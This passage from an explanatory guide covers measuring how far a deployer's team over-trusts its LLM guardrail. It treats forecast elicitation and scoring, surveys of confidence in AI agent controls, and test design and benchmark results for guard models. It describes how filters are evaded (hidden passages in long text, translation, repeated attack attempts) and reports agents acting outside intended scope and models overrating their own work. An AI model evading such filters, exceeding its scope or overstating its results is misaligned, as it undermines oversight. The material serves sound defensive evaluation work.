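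The second question produces the interval. The insurer wants a 90% interval, a range that the respondent thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true miss rate. People tend to make such ranges too narrow. Hemming and colleagues used a format that earlier research had found to reduce this overconfidence: respondents give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, then state their own level of confidence in the range. The researchers afterwards stretch or shrink every range to a common level, in their case 80%. For a 90% interval the rule is

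new bound = best estimate + (old bound − best estimate) × (90 ÷ stated confidence)

Suppose the first engineer's best estimate is 5%, and she is 60% sure that the true figure lies between 3% and 7%. The insurer moves each bound to 1.5 times its original distance from 5%, so the interval becomes 2% to 8%. If a lower bound falls below zero, the insurer sets it to zero. This stretching is only an approximation, so she should see the new interval and correct it if it doesn't match what she believes.

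*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* warns that experts sometimes report how much individual cases vary instead of how unsure they are about the overall rate. An engineer who has seen the filter miss 2% of one kind of request and 40% of another might write "2 to 40", even though he is fairly sure the overall rate is near 6%. A sentence on the form explaining the difference should prevent most of these mistakes.

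For the third question, the insurer picks cases that cover the paths in its inventory and the kinds of request it worries about most. It should include some permissible requests, so that nobody can do well by predicting a block every time. Respondents read each case but must not run it through the filter before answering.

### Separate answers, then a discussion

If the executive announces in a meeting that the filter misses 1%, a junior engineer may hesitate to write down 6%. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (2020) used the same protocol as Hemming and colleagues to rank emerging issues, and kept scores anonymous in both rounds to stop peer pressure from distorting them. The insurer can do the same by labelling each form with a role instead of a name. In a team this small, colleagues may still guess who wrote what, so someone outside the team should hold the forms.

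The role matters because people in different jobs have seen different evidence. The engineers have read the filter's logs, while the executive may have seen only the vendor's 95% figure on a slide. A team average would hide it when the engineers know the filter's weaknesses but the person who approves the launch does not.

After the first answers in Hemming and colleagues' protocol, participants see one another's anonymous estimates, discuss the reasons for them, and then privately answer again. Of the 58 people who completed the second round, 45 changed at least one estimate. Discussion improved the judgements further, and the average of a group's estimates was almost always better than its members' individual estimates. The protocol doesn't require consensus, so a security analyst who remains pessimistic can leave her estimate unchanged.

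The insurer should keep both sets of answers. The first set records the beliefs behind decisions the team has already made, such as which replies staff review, so it is the right one to use for measuring the trust gap. The second set is probably a better forecast and a better guide to what the team should do while it waits for the test.

Before opening any forms, the insurer also writes down the filter's version and threshold, the rule for combining the estimates (here a simple average), and how large a gap would change its plans. If it chose the combining rule afterwards, it could choose the one that made the gap look smallest.

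### Scoring the rates and the intervals

The insurer then runs a labelled sample of forbidden requests through the filter, and 15% get through. We treat that figure as exact for now. The team's first-round answers average 5%, so its trust gap is 10 percentage points.

| Respondent | Best estimate | 90% interval | Trust gap | Interval contains 15%? | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 5% | 2–8% | 10 points | No | 146 |
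| Engineer 2 | 6% | 3–12% | 9 points | No | 69 |
| Product manager | 3% | 1–6% | 12 points | No | 185 |
| Security analyst | 10% | 4–20% | 5 points | Yes | 16 |
| Executive | 1% | 0–3% | 14 points | No | 243 |

Only one of the five 90% intervals contains the true figure, 15%. The other four people guessed badly and also ruled out the true figure as implausible. A team that expects 5% but thinks 15% is possible may keep a manual check in reserve, but a team that has ruled out 15% probably won't.

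All five intervals concern the same filter, and most of the team had probably seen the same vendor figure, so one misleading slide could have caused all four failures. The intervals therefore can't be treated as five independent trials, in which one hit would be extremely unlikely for well-calibrated people. To judge whether someone's intervals are generally too narrow, the insurer needs that person's answers to several questions, such as the separate miss rates for typed messages, scanned letters and Spanish text, and the false alarm rate on each. Hemming and colleagues consider someone who gives 80% intervals perfectly calibrated if about eight in ten contain the truth. For 90% intervals, it would be about nine in ten.

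Scoring people only on their hit rate favours wide intervals. Someone who writes "0 to 100%" every time will never miss, but their answers are useless to the team. Hemming and colleagues therefore also score the width of each interval against the full range of everyone's answers to that question. In the table that range is 0 to 20%. The security analyst's interval covers 0.8 of it and the first engineer's only 0.3, so the analyst was right partly because her interval was wider.

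The last column combines width and accuracy in one number, using a standard formula from statistics for 90% intervals:

interval score = width + 20 × distance from the interval to the true value

The distance is zero if the interval contains the true value, and a lower score is better. The first engineer's interval is 6 points wide and ends 7 points short of 15%, so she scores 6 + 20 × 7 = 146. An answer of "0 to 100%" would score 100, better than hers but far worse than the analyst's 16. Because the multiplier is 20, respondents minimise their expected score by honestly giving an interval that they believe leaves a 5% chance of the truth lying below it and a 5% chance of it lying above. Hemming and colleagues note that nobody has established whether their own pair of measures also rewards honest answers.

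### Scoring the case-by-case forecasts

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

N is the number of cases, the forecast is the stated probability of a block, and the outcome is 1 if the filter blocks the case and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses the score to measure how well people decide with an AI system's help. It points out that the score rewards confidence when someone is right and penalises a wrong answer less if the person was unsure.

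Suppose the insurer includes ten difficult cases, all of them polite requests to change a date, and the filter blocks six. The product manager had forecast a block at 0.9 for every case. Her error is 0.1 on the six blocked cases and 0.9 on the other four:

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33

If she had forecast 0.6 throughout, she would have scored

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24

The product manager did worse than someone who knew nothing about the filter and forecast 0.5 for every case, which always scores 0.25. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports average scores between 0.17 and 0.23 for groups of people who made predictions with different kinds of AI support. Their task was different, so these figures give only a rough idea of how people score.

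When someone gives the same forecast f for every case and the filter blocks a share q of them, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (f − q)² + q × (1 − q)

For the product manager, this is 0.09 + 0.24. The 0.09 comes from overestimating the filter by 30 percentage points. Someone who knew the overall share exactly but couldn't tell the cases apart would still get the 0.24.

Only knowledge of individual cases reduces that second part. If the security analyst had forecast 0.9 for the six requests that the filter blocked and 0.3 for the four that it missed, she would have scored 0.042. Her knowledge is useful even if the filter never improves, because the insurer can have staff handle the kinds of request she doubts it will block. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how well success on individual cases can be predicted, gives the example of a car that always detects pedestrians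 by day but often fails at night. Its owner can put a human in charge after dark, so it may be safer than a car that fails less often on average but unpredictably.

Ten cases are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to rank colleagues. If the filter had blocked one more case, the product manager's score would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.25. With 100 cases, one changed outcome would move the score by 0.008.

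### Surveys of confidence in AI controls

Most published evidence about what organisations believe comes from surveys of their confidence, usually in their control over AI agents and data. One widely reported survey suggests considerable complacency. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, conducted it for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents, and questioned 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. EMA found that 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% gave agents "least-privilege" access, meaning only the permissions their task requires.

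At least 61% of respondents must therefore have been confident without enforcing least privilege, but this doesn't show that they were wrong. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 38% of respondents gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically. Some of those reviews may have found nothing excessive. EMA compared respondents' beliefs about agents' access with their descriptions of how their organisations grant it, but didn't inspect the access itself. Better evidence of a problem is that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, although an agent can also do this by misusing access that it needs.

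*The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. Osterman Research ran it for AvePoint, which sells data governance software. More than four in five respondents were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data. Yet 72% of the "very confident" and 62% of the "extremely confident" had experienced at least one AI-related incident of unauthorised access in the past year.

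AvePoint's figures don't support its suggestion that confidence may itself be a sign of risk. The more confident of the two groups had fewer incidents, and the report gives no rate for respondents who were less confident than either. If 90% of those respondents had incidents, confidence would be a sign of lower risk. A firm may also have become confident because it fixed the fault that caused last year's incident.

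Other surveys found much less confidence. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) surveyed 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives, who rated statements about their AI agents from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Only 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could control what the agents access, and 45% that they could authorise what individual agents do. Okta sells tools for managing agents' identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that 16% of 445 IT and security professionals were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to AI agents, and 44% had low confidence or none. Zenity, an AI security company, paid for that survey and helped write the questions.

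Much of the disagreement depends on which answers count as confident:

| Survey | Confident of what | All favourable answers | Strongest answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence | Agents have no more access than they need | 94% | 48.5% |
| AvePoint | Preventing unauthorised access to data | 83% | 32% |
| Okta | Identifying every agent | 47% | Under 30% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Detecting threats specific to agents | At most 56% | 16% |

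Cequence's 94% includes 45.5% who were only "somewhat confident", which people with doubts could easily choose. If only the strongest answers count, none of the surveys finds a confident majority. The questions also differ in difficulty. A manager can believe that the agents he knows about have suitable access and still doubt that he knows about all of them, so Cequence's and Okta's results could both be true of the same company.

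Wording has a similar effect on reports of incidents. AvePoint found that 88% of organisations had suffered a security breach due to AI agents in the past year, while the Cloud Security Alliance found that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent. AvePoint's list of breaches included inadequate logging of agents' actions, which many people would not call a breach unless a questionnaire offered it as an option.

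Respondents' jobs may matter too. Okta surveyed security executives, whose work is to look for weaknesses, while EMA's sample also included chief information officers, chief technology officers and IT directors. In EMA's survey, chief information or technology officers approved 54.5% of agent deployments, while security chiefs approved 15.8%. People who approve a system may be more likely to believe it is safe, but neither survey tested this.

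The sponsors all sell products that address the problem their survey found. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) quotes Cequence's technology chief, who calls such confidence a trap and then presents his company's product as the remedy. A sponsor can use a finding of low confidence just as well to sell its product, since it shows that security chiefs want help. Readers who know a sponsor's interest can therefore expect a headline about a gap, but they can't predict whether the survey will find too much confidence or too little.

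This is clearest in Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey of 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals produced with support from the security company Netskope. It reports that confidence is down, citing the 29% who felt less confident than a year earlier in their organisation's ability to defend AI systems. But 31% felt somewhat more confident and another 5% to 8% significantly more, so more respondents had gained confidence than lost it.

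Organisations without a security product to sell have also found weak controls. Deloitte, a consultancy, reports that 21% of 3,235 business and technology leaders said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents. In a European poll by ISACA, a professional association, most organisations could not say how quickly they could halt an AI system in a crisis. People who admit such weaknesses are not over-trusting the control in question.

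For *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* (2025), EY tested executives' knowledge instead of asking about their confidence. It surveyed 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. When asked to match suitable controls to five AI risks, 12% got all five right. The figure was about a quarter for chief information and technology officers, 11% for chief risk officers and 6% for chief executives.

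Getting all five right is a demanding standard. If executives had a 65% chance of getting each match right, independently of the others, only about 12% would meet it. EY, which advises companies on AI governance, didn't report how well the executives thought they had done, so the result is evidence of gaps in knowledge but not of overconfidence. It is still another reason for the insurer to record its executive's forecast separately from the engineers'.

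Staff may also recommend safeguards that they don't use. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of staff at security operations centres, nearly all participants recommended having a language model look up documents before it answers, to reduce invented facts and over-reliance, but only one reported using this method. A survey that asks which safeguards an organisation favours could easily overstate how many it has.

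These surveys mostly cover access, data and governance, and seldom guardrails. In AvePoint's, which comes closest, more than three-quarters of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could enforce guardrails on agents. But an organisation can enforce a guardrail on every agent without knowing how much it misses. None of the surveys compares a respondent's estimate of a miss rate with a test result, so none measures a trust gap.

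### How good such forecasts are likely to be

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the test results that deployers' teams forecast for their guardrails with the actual results. There is therefore no direct evidence of how large the trust gap usually is, or even whether it is usually positive. The insurer's 10 points are only an illustration and shouldn't be taken as typical.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of results from 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported their findings. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments, but the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. If the same holds for guardrails, a team's average forecast would help it rank two filters but overstate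 how well both work, and the insurer should give no extra weight to whoever sounds most certain. However, these forecasters were mostly judging other people's research, and a team whose launch plan depends on a filter has more motive to be optimistic about it.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) compares people's beliefs about AI lie-detection systems with the systems' measured accuracy. Participants in the experiment could switch to an AI system's guess about whether someone was lying. Those who hadn't learned the system's accuracy overestimated the low- and medium-quality systems but judged the high-quality one correctly. The pattern remained when the researchers asked for beliefs before showing any of the AI's guesses and paid participants according to their answers. When the researchers disclosed that a system was less accurate than people had expected, participants relied on it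 less. The participants were members of the public judging a tool that was new to them, but the result suggests that over-trust may be greatest where the safeguard is weakest.

AI models are also too optimistic about their own work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, models read the log of their own attempt and forecast its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 to 40 points, even though the prompt had contrasted the hidden cases with those used in development. Where the hidden cases were designed to differ from the development cases, the models predicted only 27% of the actual drop in score. A deployer that asks a model to build or tune its filter should record the model's forecast on the same form as everyone else's and score it the same way.

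## Measuring what a guardrail misses

The insurer compared its team's forecasts with a 15% miss rate, measured in a test where the input filter let through 60 of 400 forbidden requests. Preparing those requests was most of the work. Before running the test, the insurer had to decide exactly what it forbids, find real examples, have people label them, and lock the filter's settings. If a team rushes this preparation, its result will look just as precise but may not reflect its actual policy or customers.

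### Writing the policy as cases

The insurer forbids its assistant to help with false claims. Two careful people could disagree about whether that rule covers a customer who asks how to word a claim to get it paid quickly. The insurer therefore writes a rulebook that gives, for each rule, a definition, several requests that break it and several similar requests that don't. For example, a customer breaks the rule if he says that his pipe burst before his cover began and asks for a later date on the claim, but not if he is correcting a mistyped date and attaches a plumber's invoice. If a conversation doesn't contain enough evidence to decide, it is labelled "unknown" and counts towards neither error rate.

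A rulebook can improve the filter as well as the labels. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, models checked each action against 23 rules. When each rule was a one-sentence definition, the eight best models caught 85% to 90% of the hazards. Their false alarm rate, pooled across all the rules, was under 3%, but a false alarm on any one rule was enough to interrupt an action, so they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to the definitions raised detection for all 23 models compared, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and lowered false alarms for 21. One model's detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. The cases were synthetic and the study's author was building a product around these models, so the insurer can't count on gains of that size.

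### Finding cases in the product's own traffic

*CorrectGuard* (2026) warns that a guardrail's benchmark score before launch may be a poor guide to its performance on real traffic. The insurer therefore takes its cases from its customers' conversations with the assistant. A company that hasn't launched its product could use transcripts from a pilot or from the staffed chat the product will replace.

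Permissible cases are easy to find, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain about 995. Forbidden ones make up only 0.5% of traffic, so staff would have to read about 80,000 conversations to find 400. The insurer instead searches for conversations likely to contain forbidden requests, such as those about changes to a claim or another person's policy, and those linked to claims that its fraud investigators later rejected. It does not search the requests that the filter blocked, because a test made of requests the filter already caught would show almost no misses. Any search will miss some kinds of forbidden request, so staff also read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations. These should contain about ten forbidden requests, and the insurer can check how many of them its search would have found.

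The test needs permissible cases because a filter that blocks everything would score perfectly on forbidden ones, as the software company Red Hat points out in *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026). Some of the permissible cases should be easy to mistake for forbidden ones. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) includes harmless prompts about medicine, law and politics that share vocabulary with harmful ones. The insurer collects 200 honest corrections to a date as its equivalent, and keeps them separate from the random sample, where such corrections are much rarer.

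Cases written to defeat the filter also belong in a separate set. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that a guardrail caught about 69% of violations in a 29-case test, many of them designed to evade its known patterns. The paper adds that this figure describes how the guardrail fails, and that measuring how often it fails in real use would require a representative sample.

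Some companies can't read their customers' conversations because their privacy settings forbid storage or human review. *CorrectGuard* tests whether a language model can judge a guardrail's verdicts instead. Giving the model examples in its prompt improved its accuracy by up to 25 points, but models trained specifically for the task didn't transfer reliably to other guardrails and datasets. A team using this method still needs people to label some cases to find out how often the judging model is wrong.

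### Labelling the cases

Two claims specialists label every case separately. Neither sees the other's labels or the filter's verdict, and a third person settles disagreements. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the specialists agree on 95% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.90. A much lower figure usually means the rulebook is unclear, and the insurer should rewrite it before going on.

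A few labelling errors can greatly distort a low miss rate. Suppose 20 of the 400 "forbidden" requests are actually permissible. The filter will rightly allow nearly all of them, so the insurer will count about 20 correct decisions as misses. The true miss rate would then be about 40 in 380, or 10.5%, instead of the measured 15%. Staff should reread all 60 misses and a sample of the 340 requests that the filter caught, because correcting labels only among the misses would make the miss rate look too low.

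### Fixing the settings and running the product

The insurer divides its cases into a development set, which it uses to choose the filter's threshold, and a sealed set of the 400 forbidden requests, which it opens only for the final test. Variants of one scenario should all go into the same set, as they did in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, or the development set will reveal part of the test. If the insurer chose the threshold after seeing the final results, it would pick the one that happened to suit those cases. *GuardNet* (2026), for instance, ranks attack detectors by the best score each reaches at any threshold, so a deployer that must choose one threshold in advance should expect a lower score.

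Other settings can matter as much as the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen Guard labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the user decides how to treat "controversial" text. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, found that the model caught 47% of unsafe samples when "controversial" counted as safe and 84% when it counted as unsafe. Rewording a guard model's instructions can also change its results. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, one guard's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven sets of instructions.

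The insurer then sends each case through the whole product, with its attachments and earlier messages, from a test account that can't change real claims. Testing the filter alone would miss faults in how the product uses it, such as cutting its input short, which a better filter wouldn't fix. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, ten models caught every hazard in a small set of very long actions when they received the full text, but 65.2% of them when they received only the first 16 kilobytes.

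For each case, the insurer records the filter's verdict separately from the model's reply so that it doesn't credit the filter with the model's refusals. The layers' combined miss rate is a separate measurement.

### From 60 misses to a miss rate

The filter missed 60 of 400 forbidden requests, but another 400 from the same traffic would have given a slightly different number. The Wilson interval shows how far chance could have moved the result:

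(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured miss rate (0.15), n is the number of cases (400), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 11.8% to 18.8%. The filter therefore misses about 75 of the insurer's 500 forbidden requests a month, and plausibly 59 to 94. The team expected it to miss 25, so the trust gap is 10 points, with a range of 6.8 to 13.8. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. With only 100 cases and 15 misses, the interval would have been 9.3% to 23.3%.

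The filter also blocked 10 of the 1,000 permissible conversations. This 1% rate matches the vendor's figure, but the interval of 0.5% to 1.8% corresponds to about 540 to 1,820 wrongful blocks a month. The filter blocked 30 of the 200 honest date corrections, or 15%. Customers making these corrections are a small part of the traffic but receive far more than their share of the wrongful blocks.

An overall rate can hide large differences, so the insurer divides the 400 forbidden cases in three ways:

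| Forbidden cases | Number | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the facts of a claim | 200 | 44 | 22% | 17–28% |
| Inventing or inflating a loss | 80 | 10 | 12.5% | 7–22% |
| Another customer's records | 120 | 6 | 5% | 2–10% |
| English | 360 | 48 | 13% | 10–17% |
| Spanish | 40 | 12 | 30% | 18–45% |
| Five messages or fewer | 300 | 33 | 11% | 8–15% |
| More than five messages | 100 | 27 | 27% | 19–36% |

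The filter does worst in Spanish, which the insurer's custom category for false claims doesn't cover. The interval for Spanish is so wide that the insurer should collect more cases before deciding how serious the problem is. The same request can appear in several rows, so long conversations might look worse partly because more of them are about changing a claim. The insurer should break down false alarms the same way, since a filter could reach a low miss rate in Spanish by blocking nearly everything in that language.

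The Wilson interval assumes that the cases are independent. If the insurer had taken 40 real requests and written ten versions of each, the filter might treat all ten versions alike, and the test would give little more information than 40 cases. In the worst case, the interval would be 7% to 29%. The interval also doesn't account for wrong labels or for kinds of request the search overlooked, and adding more cases from the same search wouldn't fix either problem.

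### Familiar prompts and new ones

A deployer without its own test has to rely on published scores, which can be much higher than a guardrail would score on the deployer's traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, published by Richard Young in November 2025, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts that Young wrote. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The other nine models also did worse on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 percentage points.

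These figures are accuracies, which combine misses and false alarms. The proportion of harmless prompts differed between the two sets, with 500 in the public set and only ten in the new one, but this doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The study's totals imply that Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the forbidden public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the forbidden new ones.

One possible explanation is leakage, meaning that the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark of attack detectors, describes leakage as almost certain when any detector built on a modern foundation model is tested on a public collection of prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions).

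The new prompts may also have been harder. In many of them, the harm depends on context rather than explicit wording. Young also labelled some prompts forbidden that a general-purpose guard could reasonably allow, such as pleas for a late refund and ordinary safety questions. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove leakage. There are also too few new prompts to rank the models finely, because the margin of error is about 8 points, larger than the 6.5-point fall of the most consistent model.

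Testing guards on new prompts that match the public ones in subject, style and difficulty could separate the two explanations. A guard that had memorised the public prompts would do much worse on the new ones, while one that merely struggled with Young's harder mix would do about equally well on both. Under either explanation, a high score on public prompts gives a deployer little evidence of how the guard will handle requests that don't resemble them.

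*GuardNet* reports a more extreme example. One detector had a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, on a test set that overlapped with public data. On an unseen set its F1 was zero, so it caught nothing. However, the detector may have been tested on a task it wasn't built for, because it was designed to recognise prompt injections and the unseen set appears to consist largely of plain harmful and harmless requests.

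Published results also tend to leave out false alarm rates. *Gate AI* found that this was the figure competitors published least often. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviewed six published defences and found usable false alarm rates for only three, each measured under different conditions.

### Scores on other people's policies

Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 English samples. Qwen Guard came first, catching 84% of the unsafe samples, and the weakest model caught 16%. On average, the models caught 78% of samples about suicide and self-harm but only 43% of threats.

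Harsh and colleagues rank the guardrails by detection alone because they consider misses more dangerous than false alarms. Their figures imply that Qwen Guard also flagged about 46% of the safe samples. At that rate, the insurer would wrongly block about 46,000 conversations a month.

The insurer probably wouldn't see a rate that high, because the benchmark's safe samples are unusually difficult. They all come from a dataset with automatic toxicity scores, in which anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would raise the benchmark's unsafe share from 55% to 91%. About four-fifths of the "safe" samples must score between 0.3 and 0.5, so many of the false alarms are probably on text that people would also disagree about.

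A buyer can't choose a guard by size either, because studies disagree on whether larger guards perform better. Harsh and colleagues found no clear relation between a guard's size and its detection rate, and Young found that smaller versions beat larger ones in two model families. But *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guards on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, found that larger versions did better.

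In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the insurer's problem. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 real policies in fields such as finance, law and human resources, then had language models write examples that break the rules and similar ones that follow them. In finance, where the rules cover fraud and money laundering, IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) caught 86% of violations, Amazon's Bedrock guardrail caught 53%, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none.

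A question about laundering money needn't contain hate, violence or any other content that the core classifiers in Microsoft's service look for. A deployer that had read the service's documentation could therefore have predicted its very low score.

Newer versions were not always better. Meta's LlamaGuard 2 caught 83% of the finance violations, the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3 caught 49%, and LlamaGuard 4 caught 61%. An insurer that upgraded its filter just because a newer version was available could have made it worse at catching these violations. The examples are synthetic, and one of the organisations behind the study, Virtue AI, sells guardrails. The results are more useful for identifying products that lack coverage of a whole field than for estimating an insurer's own miss rate.

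### Languages and long texts

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger isolated the effect of language on 19 guards that check an agent's actions. In each of 1,220 labelled steps, they translated the user's original request and left everything else, including the proposed action, unchanged. They also measured how many verdicts changed when they altered only the spacing, because some guards are inconsistent even in English.

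The most sensitive guard changed 12% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% when only the spacing changed. One small guard's detection rate for attacks fell by 7.4 points when the request was in Amharic and by 4.5 points when it was in French. Medium-sized open models tended instead to block more harmless steps, raising that rate by up to 5 points. The strongest models' verdicts hardly changed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts even when the researchers removed the request, so on this benchmark it was judging from the agent's conduct alone.

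All the steps came from only 58 user requests, and a few of those accounted for most of the changed verdicts. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic. The study also provides no direct evidence about forbidden text written in another language, which the insurer's filter has to check. The insurer still has a reason to run every case several times, because one guard changed nearly 13% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed. A single run could have made that guard look noticeably better or worse than it is.

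Length can have a much larger effect. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on short unsafe passages hidden in harmless text from Wikipedia. On average, the guards caught 76% of the passages in texts of about 250 words but only 25% in texts of about 32,000 words. When the text reached the same length by repeating the unsafe passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmless text around the passage. Splitting a long text into pieces helps for this reason, although it can also put the two halves of a contradiction in different pieces.

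The study also shows that an organisation can learn little about a guard from a single score. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B caught 84% of unsafe passages in Chen and colleagues' shortest texts but only 25% of the unsafe samples in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark.

Long conversations are harder to study because the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies accumulate as the conversation gets longer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models gave fewer safe responses as users kept pursuing a harmful aim, but for this reason it doesn't attribute the decline to length alone. It used the guard model Llama Guard 4 to judge which responses were safe. In Chen and colleagues' test, that guard caught 56% of unsafe passages in the shortest texts and 7% in the longest. If it also missed more unsafe responses in longer conversations, the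 real decline may have been steeper than the paper reports. The paper partly checks for this by comparing whole-conversation scoring with single-turn scoring. A team that uses a model to score long conversations should first test the scorer on conversations of that length.

### What stricter filtering costs

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025) shows that catching the last few forbidden conversations can mean blocking many permissible ones. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested three unnamed cloud platforms before 10 March 2025. It used the same underlying model throughout and set every filter to its strictest level. The last two columns below apply each platform's rates to the insurer's 500 forbidden and 99,500 permissible conversations a month.

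| | Malicious prompts blocked (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Insurer's misses a month | Insurer's wrongful blocks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 | 1 | 236 | 100 |
| Platform 2 | 112 | 6 | 45 | 597 |
| Platform 3 | 114 | 131 | 37 | 13,035 |

Platform 3 blocked two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 and 125 more harmless ones. For the insurer, that would mean stopping eight more forbidden requests a month but wrongly blocking about 12,400 more legitimate ones. Even the gain of eight is uncertain, because a difference of two prompts in 123 could easily be due to chance.

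The insurer shouldn't take these projections as forecasts. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were questions about mathematics, which few policyholders ask. Unit 42 also chose malicious prompts that had already worked against a model, so they were harder than most. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products. The platforms are anonymous, so nobody can use the results to choose between them.

Kuamr and colleagues, whose company sells one of the guardrails they tested, hypothesise that reducing misses always reduces usefulness. This describes moving one filter's threshold well, but it doesn't hold between products, since Platform 2 caught 47 more malicious prompts than Platform 1 and wrongly blocked only five more harmless ones. It also doesn't hold for a better rulebook, which reduced both kinds of error for most models in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. A deployer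 should try other products and a better rulebook before accepting a less useful system in exchange for fewer misses.

Unit 42 tested the output filters separately, and none caught more than two harmful responses. These counts don't show how much the filters miss, because the model had often refused the malicious prompts itself, leaving nothing for the filter to block.

### When attack success rates can be compared

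Vendors and researchers often report resistance to deliberate attack as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that the attacks achieved. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions that these rates must meet to support a claim that one system is safer than another. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, with suitable definitions of success, goals and conditions. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to.

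The number of attempts often breaks the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one method of attack and 31% for another. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 responses for each goal, and the 31% from a single response. If each response had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 would be

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

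A buyer can misjudge filters by comparing attack success rates measured with different numbers of attempts. Suppose one vendor reports that attacks succeed on 2% of goals with one attempt per goal, and another reports 30% with 100 attempts per goal. If attempts were independent and every goal equally hard, the first filter's rate would rise to 87% over 100 attempts, so the second filter may be much better despite its higher reported rate.

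The second condition fails if the goals labelled harmful aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that another study had presented as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two permissible. A model that answered the two permissible prompts would have raised the attack success rate without breaking the rules.

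It also fails if the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded makes different mistakes on different systems. If α is the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one system it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so it reports 60%. On the other the shares are 76% and 16%, and it reports 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each method of attack. With T and F in hand, a tester can rearrange the formula to estimate the true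 rate:

α = (reported rate − F) ÷ (T − F)

To find T and F, people have to label a sample of transcripts from each system, much as the insurer's specialists labelled its requests.

### What an adaptive tester adds

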